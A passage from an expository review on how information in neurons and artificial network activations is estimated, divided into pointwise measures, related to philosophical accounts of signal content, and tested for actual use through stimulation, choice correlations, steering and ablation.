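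The evidence refutes the claim that compression is a universal phase of training or a requirement for generalisation. Some networks do cluster their inputs, and this may help them in particular cases. The experiments described here used small networks, so they don't show how much clustering occurs in large language models. The same method would be harder to apply to such models, because a layer with thousands of neurons can keep almost any set of examples apart, even with very coarse bins.

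### What a finite sample can show

Even when noise makes the mutual information finite, researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of trials or examples. The simplest method is to count how often each response follows each stimulus and treat these frequencies as the true probabilities. With few trials, this overestimates the information. For example, if an experimenter shows two stimuli once each to a neuron whose responses don't depend on the stimulus, and the two responses happen to differ, the estimate is 1 bit, although the true value is zero.

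For independent stimuli and responses, the average error is roughly

(S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where S is the number of stimuli, R is the number of possible responses and N is the number of trials. With 8 stimuli, 10 possible responses and 160 trials, a neuron that carries no information would appear to carry about 0.28 bits. Ten times as many trials would reduce this to 0.03.

The approximation fails when there are more possible responses than trials, which happens quickly as neurons are added. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns. If all are equally likely whatever the stimulus, few will occur more than once in 160 trials. Most patterns will seem to identify a stimulus, and the estimate will be about 2.9 of the 3 possible bits. Experimenters can detect this error by shuffling the stimulus labels, which removes any real information, and repeating the calculation.

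Guarantees require many more trials. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sufficient number, which grows with the product of S and R, the numbers of stimuli and responses. For 95 per cent confidence that the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most 0.1, about 11,700 trials is enough with 8 stimuli and 10 responses, and about 1.1 million with 8 stimuli and 1,024 responses.

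David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a more general limit in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018). Some methods use a sample to certify, with high confidence, that the mutual information is at least a certain amount. If such a method assumes nothing about the underlying probability distribution, the largest amount it can certify grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

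The proof starts with entropy, which mutual information can never exceed. Suppose a researcher draws N values that are all different. The source might have unlimited possible values, or only a few hundred times N², because repeats would be unlikely in either case. The researcher cannot distinguish these cases from the sample, and so cannot certify more entropy than the smaller source has.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives a simple version of the limit, in which n samples can certify about log₂ n bits. A million samples could certify about 20 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ samples. No finite number of samples could confirm that a noiseless layer's information is infinite.

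This limit applies to guarantees made without assumptions. Goldfeld and colleagues did better by using the known form of the noise, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For one small network, their guarantee required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result.

### Noise the network can tolerate

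The number of bits measured for a deterministic layer therefore depends on both the layer and the chosen noise level or resolution. Usable information depends instead on a chosen family of decoders. Interference from other features can act as noise when we measure information about a single feature, but not about the whole input, because the input includes those features. The choice of noise or resolution would be less arbitrary if it came from the network itself.

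Rounding is a candidate because every computer rounds numbers, but standard 32-bit numbers have up to about 4 billion levels. When Saxe and colleagues used the computer's full precision as their bins, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Coarser rounding gives more informative results, and it is part of how some networks operate, since engineers use it to run them on phones. However, when Lorenzen and colleagues reduced the activity to 16 levels so that more layers lost information, the network also fitted its task less well. Coarse bins can therefore erase differences that a more precise network needs.

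Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, is less suitable because the neurons that remain on keep their exact values, so the information about a continuous input can still be infinite. Butakov and colleagues instead used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a random number close to 1. This makes the information finite, but engineers normally turn dropout off after training, so the finite value describes the network only during training.

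Researchers can also measure how much noise a network tolerates. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with different amounts of noise in neurons whose activity ranged from −1 to 1. The networks averaged 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. A standard deviation of about 0.1 is therefore a reasonable choice of noise level for these networks, because much smaller differences in activity evidently matter little to the task. But each network had adapted to its noise during training, so a network trained without any might tolerate less.

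Tolerated noise also solves the problem of the two linear neurons. Suppose the final output can vary with a standard deviation of τ before the errors matter. The first neuron can then tolerate noise with a standard deviation of τ/w₂, taking both weights as positive, and the information becomes

I = ½ log₂(1 + w₁²w₂²/τ²).

This depends on the weights only through their product, so two networks that compute the same output get the same figure. If the product is 1 and τ is 0.1, the figure is 3.3 bits. Halving τ raises it to 4.3 bits. Someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable, but that decision is about the network's performance rather than the width of a bin.

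Using the same amount of noise for every neuron in a layer would be a poor choice, because later layers may respond to tiny changes in one neuron and ignore another altogether. If the noise is small enough to preserve those tiny changes, the figure for mutual information will include information from the neuron that the network ignores. A better figure would allow more noise wherever later layers are less sensitive. It would then measure the information available to those layers, which is closer to the second view than to the first.

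## What does a single activation state say?

Mutual information is an average over all stimuli and responses, but an animal or a network acts on one state at a time, and claims about content usually concern a particular state, such as this neuron firing now. Researchers can divide the average into contributions from single responses or stimuli in several ways. These methods can give different results, even on whether a given response adds information or takes it away.

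### Dividing the average between responses

In 1999, the neuroscientists DeWeese and Meister compared two measures. Specific information is the fall in uncertainty about the stimulus once a response r has occurred:

i(r) = H(S) − H(S | r).

Specific surprise is the distance between the stimulus probabilities before and after the response:

D(r) = Σ p(s | r) log₂ [p(s | r) / p(s)].

This is the pointwise information between r and each stimulus, averaged using the probabilities after the response.

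Suppose an experimenter shows stimulus A on 70 per cent of trials and B, C and D on 10 per cent each. A neuron always fires for B, C and D, but fires for A only one time in seven. It fires on 40 per cent of all trials, and when it fires, the four stimuli are equally likely.

| Response | Share of trials | Chance of A | Chance of each of B, C and D | Specific information | Specific surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
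| Fires | 40% | 25% | 25% | −0.64 | +0.62 |
| Silent | 60% | 100% | 0% | +1.36 | +0.51 |
| Average | | | | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Both measures average to the mutual information, 0.56 bits, but they have opposite signs when the neuron fires. A is a good guess before the neuron fires, but there is no good guess afterwards. Uncertainty therefore rises from 1.36 to 2 bits, which makes specific information negative. Specific surprise is positive because the probabilities have changed a lot.

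Specific surprise measures how much a response changes the probabilities, so it can never be negative. But it doesn't add up over successive responses. Suppose a second neuron's response brings the probabilities back to 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. The two surprises are 0.62 and 0.64 bits, but the surprise of the two responses together is zero. Specific information gives −0.64 and +0.64, which correctly add up to zero. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) credits DeWeese and Meister with proving that no other measure of this kind is additive. Early neuroscience studies often overlooked the fact that surprise isn't additive, and Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, advise caution with results from before 1999 that rely on it.

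Specific information also has a drawback, because its sign can depend on how finely the experimenter divides the stimuli. If the experimenter groups B, C and D into a single stimulus, "not A", firing lowers the uncertainty from 0.88 to 0.81 bits, so specific information is +0.07 instead of −0.64. Specific surprise stays at 0.62, because firing makes B, C and D more likely by the same factor.

Unlike these two measures, pointwise information depends on which stimulus was present. If the neuron fires and the stimulus is B, the pointwise information is log₂ (0.25/0.1), or +1.32 bits. If the stimulus is A, it is log₂ (0.25/0.7), or −1.49 bits. Wibral and colleagues call a response with negative pointwise information misinformative, because it makes the true stimulus seem less likely to an observer.

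*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) writes each pointwise value as the difference between two nonnegative amounts, log₂ [1/p(r)] minus log₂ [1/p(r | s)]. For firing, the first amount is 1.32 bits whatever the stimulus. The second is 0 bits for B, C and D, but 2.81 bits for A, because firing is so unusual when A is present.

A large specific surprise therefore doesn't show that a message was received accurately. If 0s and 1s are equally common, a channel that flips every bit gives each message 1 bit of specific surprise, the same as a perfect channel. *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation* (2019) splits each message's surprise into copied and transformed information. Information counts as copied only if sending a message makes that same message more likely to arrive.

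### Dividing it between stimuli

An experimenter may instead want to know how well a neuron encodes a particular stimulus. Both measures work in this direction too, with stimulus and response swapped. In 2003, the neuroscientist Daniel Butts proposed another, stimulus-specific information (SSI), which is the average specific information of the responses that a stimulus produces:

SSI(s) = Σ p(r | s) i(r).

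Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compares these three with a fourth, local information, which is the mutual information between the response and whether or not the stimulus was s. For the neuron above, the four measures give these values in bits:

| Measure | Stimulus A | Each of B, C and D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific surprise | 0.23 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
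| Specific information | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SSI | 1.07 | −0.64 | 0.56 |
| Local information | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The neuron encodes A worst by the top two measures and best by the other two. SSI is negative for B even though firing raises the probability of B from 10 to 25 per cent, so a negative value doesn't mean an observer has moved further from the truth. Local information does not average to the mutual information, but any weighted mixture of specific surprise and specific information does, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the total.

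Bezzi uses a simulated place cell to show how much the choice of measure can matter. The cell fires at a variable rate in one part of a track and is silent everywhere else. By three of the measures, the cell encodes its firing location best, but by specific information it encodes that location worst, because its firing rate is least predictable there. Bezzi concludes that the right measure depends on the question. SSI suits the question of how much an observer typically learns when a stimulus appears, while specific information measures how predictable the neuron's response is.

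### Peak or flank

Using SSI, Butts and Goldman found, as described earlier, that noise moves a model neuron's best-encoded stimulus from the flank of its tuning curve to the peak. In real neurons, the best-encoded stimulus can be in either place. At the average firing rate from one set of V1 recordings, a neuron best encodes the stimulus at its peak. At three times that rate, the noise is relatively smaller, and the neuron encodes stimuli near the steep flanks slightly better than the one at the peak. A cricket's wind-sensitive neuron best encodes winds about 67 degrees from its preferred direction, but tripling its noise moves the best-encoded wind to the peak. When Butts and Goldman calculated how much information the same neuron adds to that from the cricket's other three, the noise had to be five times the measured level before the neuron added the most information about the wind at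 its peak.

The stimuli for which a neuron is most useful also depend on the task. If the only possible stimuli are two directions 6 degrees apart, the neuron is most useful when they fall on its flank, however noisy it is. If they are opposite directions, it is most useful when one of them is near its peak. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, add that in large populations SSI is highest for much the same stimuli as Fisher information, which is greatest where the tuning curve is steepest.

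So the usual label for a neuron, the stimulus that drives it hardest, is often a poor guide to what the neuron carries most information about, which can change with the noise, the task and the other neurons. The preferred stimuli of a whole population can also be a poor guide to what it encodes. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* applies SSI to retinal cells whose preferred directions form a few clusters, and concludes that the cells still encode all directions of motion evenly.

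### A list instead of a number

None of these numbers shows which stimuli a response has made more or less likely. In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that the content of a signal is the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities:

⟨log₂ [p(s₁ | r)/p(s₁)], log₂ [p(s₂ | r)/p(s₂)], …⟩.

When the neuron in the example fires, the list for A, B, C and D is −1.49, +1.32, +1.32, +1.32. The average of these entries, weighted by the new probabilities, is the specific surprise, 0.62.

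*The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac, 2017) argues that the same list captures a signal's natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. Smoke's list has large positive entries for fire, danger and poor visibility, and perhaps a negative one for a thunderstorm. Signals with similar meanings, such as dark clouds and low air pressure, have similar lists.

The list also gives meaning a direction, which mutual information lacks because its value for smoke and fire is the same in either order. Smoke is an event whose content is a set of changes in probability, and that set cannot in turn mean smoke.

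A list suits graded information well because every entry is an amount. It is less clear whether a list gives determinate content. For the farm animal's state A, Usher's rule picks out horses, whereas Skyrms and Isaac keep the entries for all three animals: +0.61 for horses, −0.39 for cows and −2.39 for dogs. They can also handle the predator that cannot tell droneflies from honeybees, since its state has the same entry for both. But they can do this because they no longer try to identify the one thing that the state represents.

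The possibilities and their probabilities determine the list. In simple models of signalling, the modeller fixes both. Birch acknowledges in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that outside these models it can be hard to say which possibilities belong on the list. Isaac's general version has an entry for every event in the probability model, which he considers an advantage. He thinks the correlations exist whether or not any organism uses them, and that it is organisms that treat some events as signs and others as what they signify.

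The format is also disputed. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) list the new probabilities instead of the changes. The neuron's firing then has the content 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25. A signal that changes no probabilities would still have such a list, so they stipulate that it has no content.

### Can a list be false?

Most philosophers expect content to be something that can be true or false. Skyrms treats such content as a special case that arises when a signal reduces some probabilities to zero. The neuron's silence rules out B, C and D, so the content of its silence is that A is present. The neuron's firing rules out nothing, so it has a list but no content that can be true or false. Noisy neurons produce few responses that completely rule anything out.

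Birch points out that even in the special case, the content can never be false. If the neuron's silence rules out B, for example, that content would be false only if the neuron were silent when B was present. But silence rules out B only if this never happens. A single exception would give B a probability above zero, so silence would no longer rule it out.

Isaac accepts that natural meaning works like this. If damp grass smokes without burning, the smoke is not in error, because fire is still more probable when there is smoke. A mismatch could arise only if the statistics changed over time, and Isaac leaves the details of that case to future research.

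One could add that a list of probabilities can be more or less accurate without being true or false. If it rains, a forecast of a 25 per cent chance of rain was not false, but a forecast of 70 per cent would have been more helpful. Pointwise information scores the neuron's firing in this way, at −1.49 bits when A is present and +1.32 bits when B is. This reply covers single mistakes but not systematic ones, because the probabilities in the list come from the actual frequencies and so are always right on average. An animal that consistently overestimated danger would still have internal states whose lists gave danger its correct probability.

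Other replies consider how animals use a signal. A standard example is the female *Photuris* firefly, which imitates the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the males that respond. Skyrms originally argued that the flash raises the probability of a mate and also of a predator, and he called it a half-truth.

Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry if the population were at the nearest equilibrium in which each state of the world had its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object that the nearest such equilibrium may be the wrong one. Their example has three states and three signals. Senders occasionally use signal 2 in state 3 but never in state 2, yet Birch's rule can still imply that signal 2 means state 2.

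Their own proposal is to look only at situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Among *Photinus* fireflies, the flash correlates with the presence of a receptive female, so it means that one is present, and it is false when a predator produces it. The rule doesn't assign a meaning to a signal that nobody uses in such situations.

Shea and colleagues keep the list of probabilities and add a second list of how much each state contributes to explaining why senders and receivers keep using the signal. A vervet monkey's snake alarm may usually be false, but its content is still "snake" if the call persists because it protects monkeys when there is a snake. They argue that this content can't be determined from the probabilities alone, because those would be the same even if receivers always responded in the worst possible way.

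On all three replies, then, probabilities alone don't determine when a signal is false. Skyrms argued in 2010 that a signal's meaning is just the information it carries, but he and Barrett now agree that the two can differ.

The question of how a signal is used still applies to neurons in the same brain, although deception is hardly an issue because they share the animal's interests. *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors* (Shea, 2014) discusses a model by Beck and colleagues of how monkeys judge the main direction of a group of moving dots. In the model, activity in the motion area MT represents how probable each direction is at that moment. Neurons in another area, LIP, add up this evidence over time, and a later stage picks the most probable direction.

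If the model is right, one pattern of activity represents a list of probabilities, much as Skyrms supposed. But activity in LIP also carries information about activity in MT, the light reaching the eye and the animal's next eye movement. Shea argues that only the information that explains how the monkey earns its rewards counts as content. This is a good reason to separate content from information, though the argument that monkeys represent probabilities relies partly on showing that calculating with probabilities could produce their near-optimal choices.

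### One reading of a superposed feature

The same measures apply to a single activation in an artificial network. The earlier layer has 100 dimensions and 1,000 features in random directions, and each feature is on (1) for one input in 100 and otherwise off (0). The interference in any one reading is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The table shows what a single reading implies about its feature, with the last four columns in bits.

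| Reading | Chance the feature is on | List entry for "on" | List entry for "off" | Specific information | Specific surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007% | −7.20 | +0.01 | +0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | +5.91 | −1.31 | −0.89 | 3.02 |
| 1.5 | 99.6% | +6.64 | −7.79 | +0.04 | 6.57 |

A reading of 1 is exactly what the feature would produce without interference, yet there is still a 40 per cent chance that the feature is off. The feature is so rare that unusually large interference is almost as likely an explanation. Specific information is negative because we were nearly certain that the feature was off before the reading and are much less certain after it. It would be strange to say that the reading carries less than no information about the feature, so specific surprise or the full list describes it better.

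The list still depends on the base rate. Suppose the input comes from a document in which the feature is on half the time, and the interference is unchanged. After a reading of 1, the feature is now more likely to be on than before, at 99 per cent, but the entry for "on" falls from +5.91 to +0.99 because the probability had less room to rise. A researcher also has to decide whether to use the base rate for the document or for all the training data.

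The formats also differ for the neuron whose activity is one feature minus another. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, an activity of zero means that either both are off (99.7 per cent likely) or both are on (0.3 per cent). The list of changes has the same entry for each possibility, +0.14, because both always produce zero. Only the probabilities show that both being off is far more likely. An activity of 1 leaves one possibility, that the first feature is on and the second is off. So a state can have definite content in Skyrms's sense even when features overlap, at least in a network without noise.

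### Pointwise measures of language

Isaac's main evidence for the list of changes comes from text. In 2007, Bullinaria and Levy counted how often words occurred near one another in a large collection of text. They gave each word a list of pointwise values showing how much more or less common every other word was near it than in the text as a whole. They then tested whether words with similar lists had similar meanings, for instance by using the lists to answer synonym questions from an English exam.

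The lists with all negative entries replaced by zero did best in Bullinaria and Levy's tests, and the unaltered lists did worst. Isaac attributes the poor result to the limited amount of text, which can produce very large negative entries for words that rarely occur together. That is plausible, but the successful lists omit everything that a word makes less likely, so they support only part of the proposal. They also describe how words relate to one another in text, not what any state inside a language model represents.

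Usable information has a pointwise version that applies to a model's activity more directly. For one example with the correct answer y and activity h, it is

log₂ [q(y | h) / q(y)],

where q(y | h) is the probability that a decoder gives the correct answer when it has the activity, and q(y) is the probability that the best decoder gives it without. In 2022, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta used this quantity, with the input text in place of h, to measure how difficult individual examples are for a language model.

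For a reading of 1 in the table, an ideal decoder scores +5.91 bits if the feature is on and −1.31 if it is off, matching the two entries in the list. An overconfident decoder that gives "on" a probability of 90 per cent instead of 60 scores +6.49 and −3.31 in the same two cases. It averages 2.57 bits on such readings, compared with the ideal decoder's 3.02. Unlike the probabilities in Skyrms's list, a decoder's probabilities can therefore be systematically wrong. But scoring a decoder still requires a correct answer for each example, which the researcher usually supplies when the decoder is a probe.

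## Does the system use what can be decoded?

A decoder can read a variable from activity that does not affect behaviour. To find out what a system uses, researchers can change its activity and see whether its behaviour changes in the expected way. They can also check whether random variation in the activity predicts what the system does.

### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

Salzman, Britten and Newsome's experiment is the best-known example of changing neural activity directly. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes it alongside other tests of whether monkeys use neurons in the motion area MT. Neighbouring MT neurons prefer similar directions of motion, so a weak electric current can activate a small group that mostly shares one preference. The monkeys did the moving-dots task described earlier, in which some dots moved together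 in the neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one. The experimenters applied the current in a random half of the trials.

Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites in three animals. At 29 of those 30, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. Stimulation had the same effect as making an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots move in that direction at one site, and an extra 20.1 per cent at another. *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that researchers stimulate while the monkey watches the dots because the artificial and visual signals can then combine into more natural activity.

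The effect was also local. Stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, biased choices in opposite directions. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the neurons covered. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later found that stimulation also sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed the others, as extra visual evidence would.

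Lesions gave similar results. After the experimenters destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. The lesion did not impair its judgements of orientation, or of motion in the other half of the visual field. The monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey that lost all of MT on one side had a permanent deficit, but the deficit shrank with time, so other pathways can partly compensate for the loss of MT. Normal performance some time after a lesion therefore doesn't prove that the animal never used the area.

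A neuron's selectivity alone does not show what it contributes to perception. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998), in *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth*, point out that some neurons sensitive to depth may have roles other than depth perception. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites while monkeys judged direction. The effect on their judgements depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were also tuned to depth, so neurons that carry information about direction don't all contribute equally to judging it.

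### Predicting choices from noise

A neuron's choice correlation is the correlation between its response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus, across repeats of the same stimulus. If the animal's estimate is a weighted sum of the responses, with weights w, the choice correlation of neuron k is

C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw)),

where Σ is the noise covariance and σ_k is the standard deviation of the neuron's noise. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, stress that this depends on the weights of all the neurons with which neuron k shares noise. A neuron that the animal ignores can therefore still predict its choices.

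This can be misleading. For the earlier pair of neurons, with slopes of 1 and 0 and a noise correlation of 0.5, the best decoder subtracts half of the untuned neuron's response from the tuned neuron's to cancel the shared noise.

| How the animal reads the pair | Choice correlation, tuned neuron | Choice correlation, untuned neuron | J of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the untuned neuron | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
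| Uses it to cancel noise | 0.87 | 0 | 1.33 |

The untuned neuron predicts the animal's estimates only when the animal ignores it. Silencing the neuron would show whether the animal uses it, because J would fall from 1.33 to 1 if it did and would otherwise stay the same.

Silencing real neurons can be harder to interpret. When monkeys judge their direction of movement, neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predict their choices better than neurons in MSTd do, yet only inactivating MSTd impairs performance. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that the monkeys could be giving VIP either too much weight or too little, depending on the structure of the shared noise, and that either explanation fits both results. The brain may also change its weights when an area stops working.

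Choice correlations are easier to interpret if the animal decodes optimally. The noise covariance then cancels out of the formula, and each neuron's choice correlation equals the animal's discrimination threshold divided by the neuron's threshold. Experimenters can test this prediction by recording neurons one at a time.

Newsome and colleagues found that 76 per cent of 60 MT neurons had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's. If the monkeys used MT optimally, the rule would require a neuron whose threshold matched the monkey's to have a choice correlation of 1, so its noise alone would determine the monkey's estimates. That is implausible for one neuron among so many, which suggests that the monkeys did not use MT optimally for this task.

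*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to non-linear decoding. Suppose a neuron's response to an edge reverses sign when the dark and light sides swap. If both versions are equally common, the neuron's average response is the same at every orientation, but its average squared response varies with orientation. Researchers can therefore calculate choice correlations for squares and products of responses. In V1 recordings from monkeys that judged which of two distributions an orientation came from, the results were consistent with near-optimal decoding.

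Nogueira, Peltier and colleagues, in *The Effects of Population Tuning and Trial-by-Trial Variability on Information Encoding*, asked which properties of a population affect both its information and the animal's performance. They wrote d′, the separation between the responses to two stimuli relative to the noise, as a product:

d′ = |Δf| × √(Σᵢ cos²θᵢ / σᵢ²).

The first factor, the population signal, is the distance between the two average responses. The second factor, the projected precision, is high when there is little noise in the direction that separates them. Here σᵢ² is the noise variance along the i-th independent direction, and θᵢ is the angle between that direction and the line joining the averages.

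They tested this on recordings from four monkeys, covering three tasks and two brain areas. From each recording, they repeatedly drew random sets of trials, then compared only sets that differed in one property and were nearly the same in the others. Both factors were related to decoding accuracy and to the monkeys' performance. When these factors were held constant, the average noise correlation and overall activity had negligible or inconsistent effects. This links encoded information to behaviour more closely than decoding alone does, but the evidence is correlational, and the analysis used groups of at most ten recorded units.

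### A mouse less precise than its visual cortex

The decoder that Stringer and colleagues applied to mouse V1 had a discrimination threshold about 100 times lower than that of mice in behavioural tests. Since J is inversely proportional to the square of the threshold, the mice behaved as if they used about a ten-thousandth of the J available in V1.

One explanation is that later stages read V1 poorly. Consistent with this, several studies found that only a small fraction of the stimulus information in sensory and association areas informed the animals' choices. Another explanation is that V1 carries less information than the decoder suggests. Rumyantsev and colleagues estimated that, as more neurons are included, this information levels off at about the precision of mouse behaviour. But the later recordings suggest that it keeps growing well beyond 1,000 neurons, which would make this match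 less convincing.

The mice may also have learned the task incompletely, pursued other goals or stopped paying attention. But inattention alone can't explain a hundredfold gap. Guessing on a fifth of trials would raise the threshold of a mouse that otherwise used V1 perfectly by only about 30 per cent.

The decoder also has an easier task than the mouse. Its gratings differ only in orientation, whereas ordinary vision must handle changes in position, lighting and contrast, which Yang and colleagues call nuisance variables. A way of decoding V1 that is ideal for one kind of grating may be useless for other images, so a mouse may have good reason to decode V1 less precisely but more generally. Measuring information at successive stages of the visual system could show where the precision disappears, but would require recordings from large populations of neurons in each area.

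### Shared noise that helps the reader

Noise correlations that reduce the encoded information may still improve behaviour if the brain doesn't read activity optimally. Some neuroscientists argue that this happens because a neuron typically adds up its inputs over only 5 to 10 milliseconds, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make it fire than the same number spread out in time.

Suppose two input neurons each spike in 10 per cent of 5-millisecond windows for one stimulus and 5 per cent for another, and the stimuli are equally likely. The table gives the information about the stimulus per window, in bits.

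| What is measured | Independent inputs | Noise correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 0.0132 | 0.0115 |
| A reader that fires only if both inputs spike | 0.0017 | 0.0024 |
| A reader that fires if either input spikes | 0.0127 | 0.0114 |

The correlation reduces the information in the inputs by 12 per cent, but for the reader that needs both spikes, it increases the information in the output by 39 per cent. The other reader transmits far more information and does better without the correlation. The argument therefore depends on how real neurons combine their inputs.

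Some behavioural evidence suggests that noise correlations can improve performance even when they reduce the information about a stimulus. In the posterior parietal cortex of mice, an area involved in turning perception into action, correlations reduced this information but were stronger on correct trials than on errors. The mice's choices also followed the decoded stimulus more closely when different neurons signalled the same stimulus, and a model fitted to the choices predicted that the correlations improved performance overall. However, the mice may have been more attentive on correct trials. In another experiment, mice were better at reporting artificial stimulation of their neurons when the spikes were more synchronised. This is causal evidence that synchrony can help behaviour, but it does not show that natural noise correlations do.

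### Six claims about a feature

Researchers can intervene more precisely in artificial networks than in brains, but they still need to say what each test shows. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature, including the three mentioned earlier.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activity depends statistically on the feature | A decoder improves on a prediction made without the activity |
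| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can recover the feature | The error stays within a set tolerance |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's direction | The recovered direction matches the true one, apart from its sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activity | The network behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The network uses the feature | Changing the feature alters behaviour through the claimed pathway |
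| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation captures how the network works | It correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

A higher level does not always imply the lower ones. The earlier autoencoder that merged "animal" and "dog" into a single entry reconstructed the activity perfectly, so its output could replace the original, but it had not identified the network's own features. An explanation can also preserve a network's behaviour without describing how the network produces it.

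Most decoding results reach only the first two levels. Stimulating MT comes close to the fifth, because it changed a particular judgement in a predictable direction and by a measurable amount.

### Steering and ablation

Ablation removes a feature from a network's activity, much as a lesion removes neurons. Steering adds to the feature or sets it to a chosen value, which is more like stimulating neurons.

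Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million entries, about 65 per cent of which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (pieces of text). For selected entries, they tested whether the relevant concept was present when the entry was active, and whether changing the entry's value produced related behaviour. One entry responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Changing entries associated with deception, sycophancy and bias affected the model's output.

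This is good evidence that later layers respond to these directions. It doesn't show that the model relies on them at their normal strength, or that the effect passes through the expected pathway. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to test whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations. Ablation is a better test of reliance, but a feature may seem unimportant because another compensates for its loss.

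Steering can also change a model's behaviour by altering a different feature from the one intended. Suppose the later layers of the earlier model, which stored truth and familiarity along perpendicular directions, use only familiarity. A researcher might subtract the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones, then add the difference to the activity for a new statement. If truth and familiarity agree 90 per cent of the time, this also shifts the activity along the familiarity direction, by 80 per cent of the distance between unfamiliar and familiar. The model's behaviour changes, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it uses truth. Changing the activity along each direction separately would reveal the mistake.

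### Storing a feature and computing with it

Computing new features takes more neurons than storing the results, because the weights have to specify what to compute. Adler and Shavit prove this by counting the bits required. Suppose a network has to report, for each of d′ pairs of features, whether both are on. There are d′! ways to order these outputs, so specifying one takes about d′ log d′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of m neurons has only about m² weights of limited precision, so m must be at least of order √(d′ log d′) for the weights to be able to specify any ordering. Storing the outputs takes only on the order of log d′ neurons if few are on at once.

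Computing a million outputs takes about 3,700 neurons, while storing them takes about 14. These figures use natural logarithms and omit constants. A network built for a single fixed task can sometimes be much smaller.

Overlapping computation is possible in principle. Hänni and others (2024) connected each neuron to a random subset of the input features and set its threshold so that it responds only when at least two of those features are on. A decoder checks whether a particular pair is on by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but averaging over enough neurons keeps the error small if few features are active.

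The same work proves that some random, untrained networks make every such combination readable. A probe that reads "French and about food" may therefore have found a combination that the network never learned to compute and does not use.

Evidence that trained networks compute this way comes from small models, and one apparent example depended on an unintended effect of the network's design. Braun and others (2025) trained a network of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that its neurons were sharing the computation. But Bhagat and others (2026) found that the design had accidentally mixed the features in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

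Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a similar network without the mixing, and it again handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When they changed the training objective to penalise large errors more heavily, the new network spread its errors across all the features. It used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and shared each neuron among 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons for another, the strongest output changed to the second feature in every pair they tested. This result goes further than showing that a probe can decode the features, because it supports a specific account of how the network works.

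### Does use determine content?

Philosophers who write about language models generally want more than decodable information before they call a state a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something:

- the state has mutual information with the thing;
- the system can exploit that information;
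- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman doesn't claim that all four conditions are necessary. The second requires the system to use the state in a way that fits its content. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk is using the map but not its information about the streets.

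A system can have a representation even if its behaviour is unsuccessful. Someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Yetman therefore rejects the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that correct representation must explain success. Yetman argues that at least some language models meet the conditions for representation, and that their behaviour is not just memorised responses.

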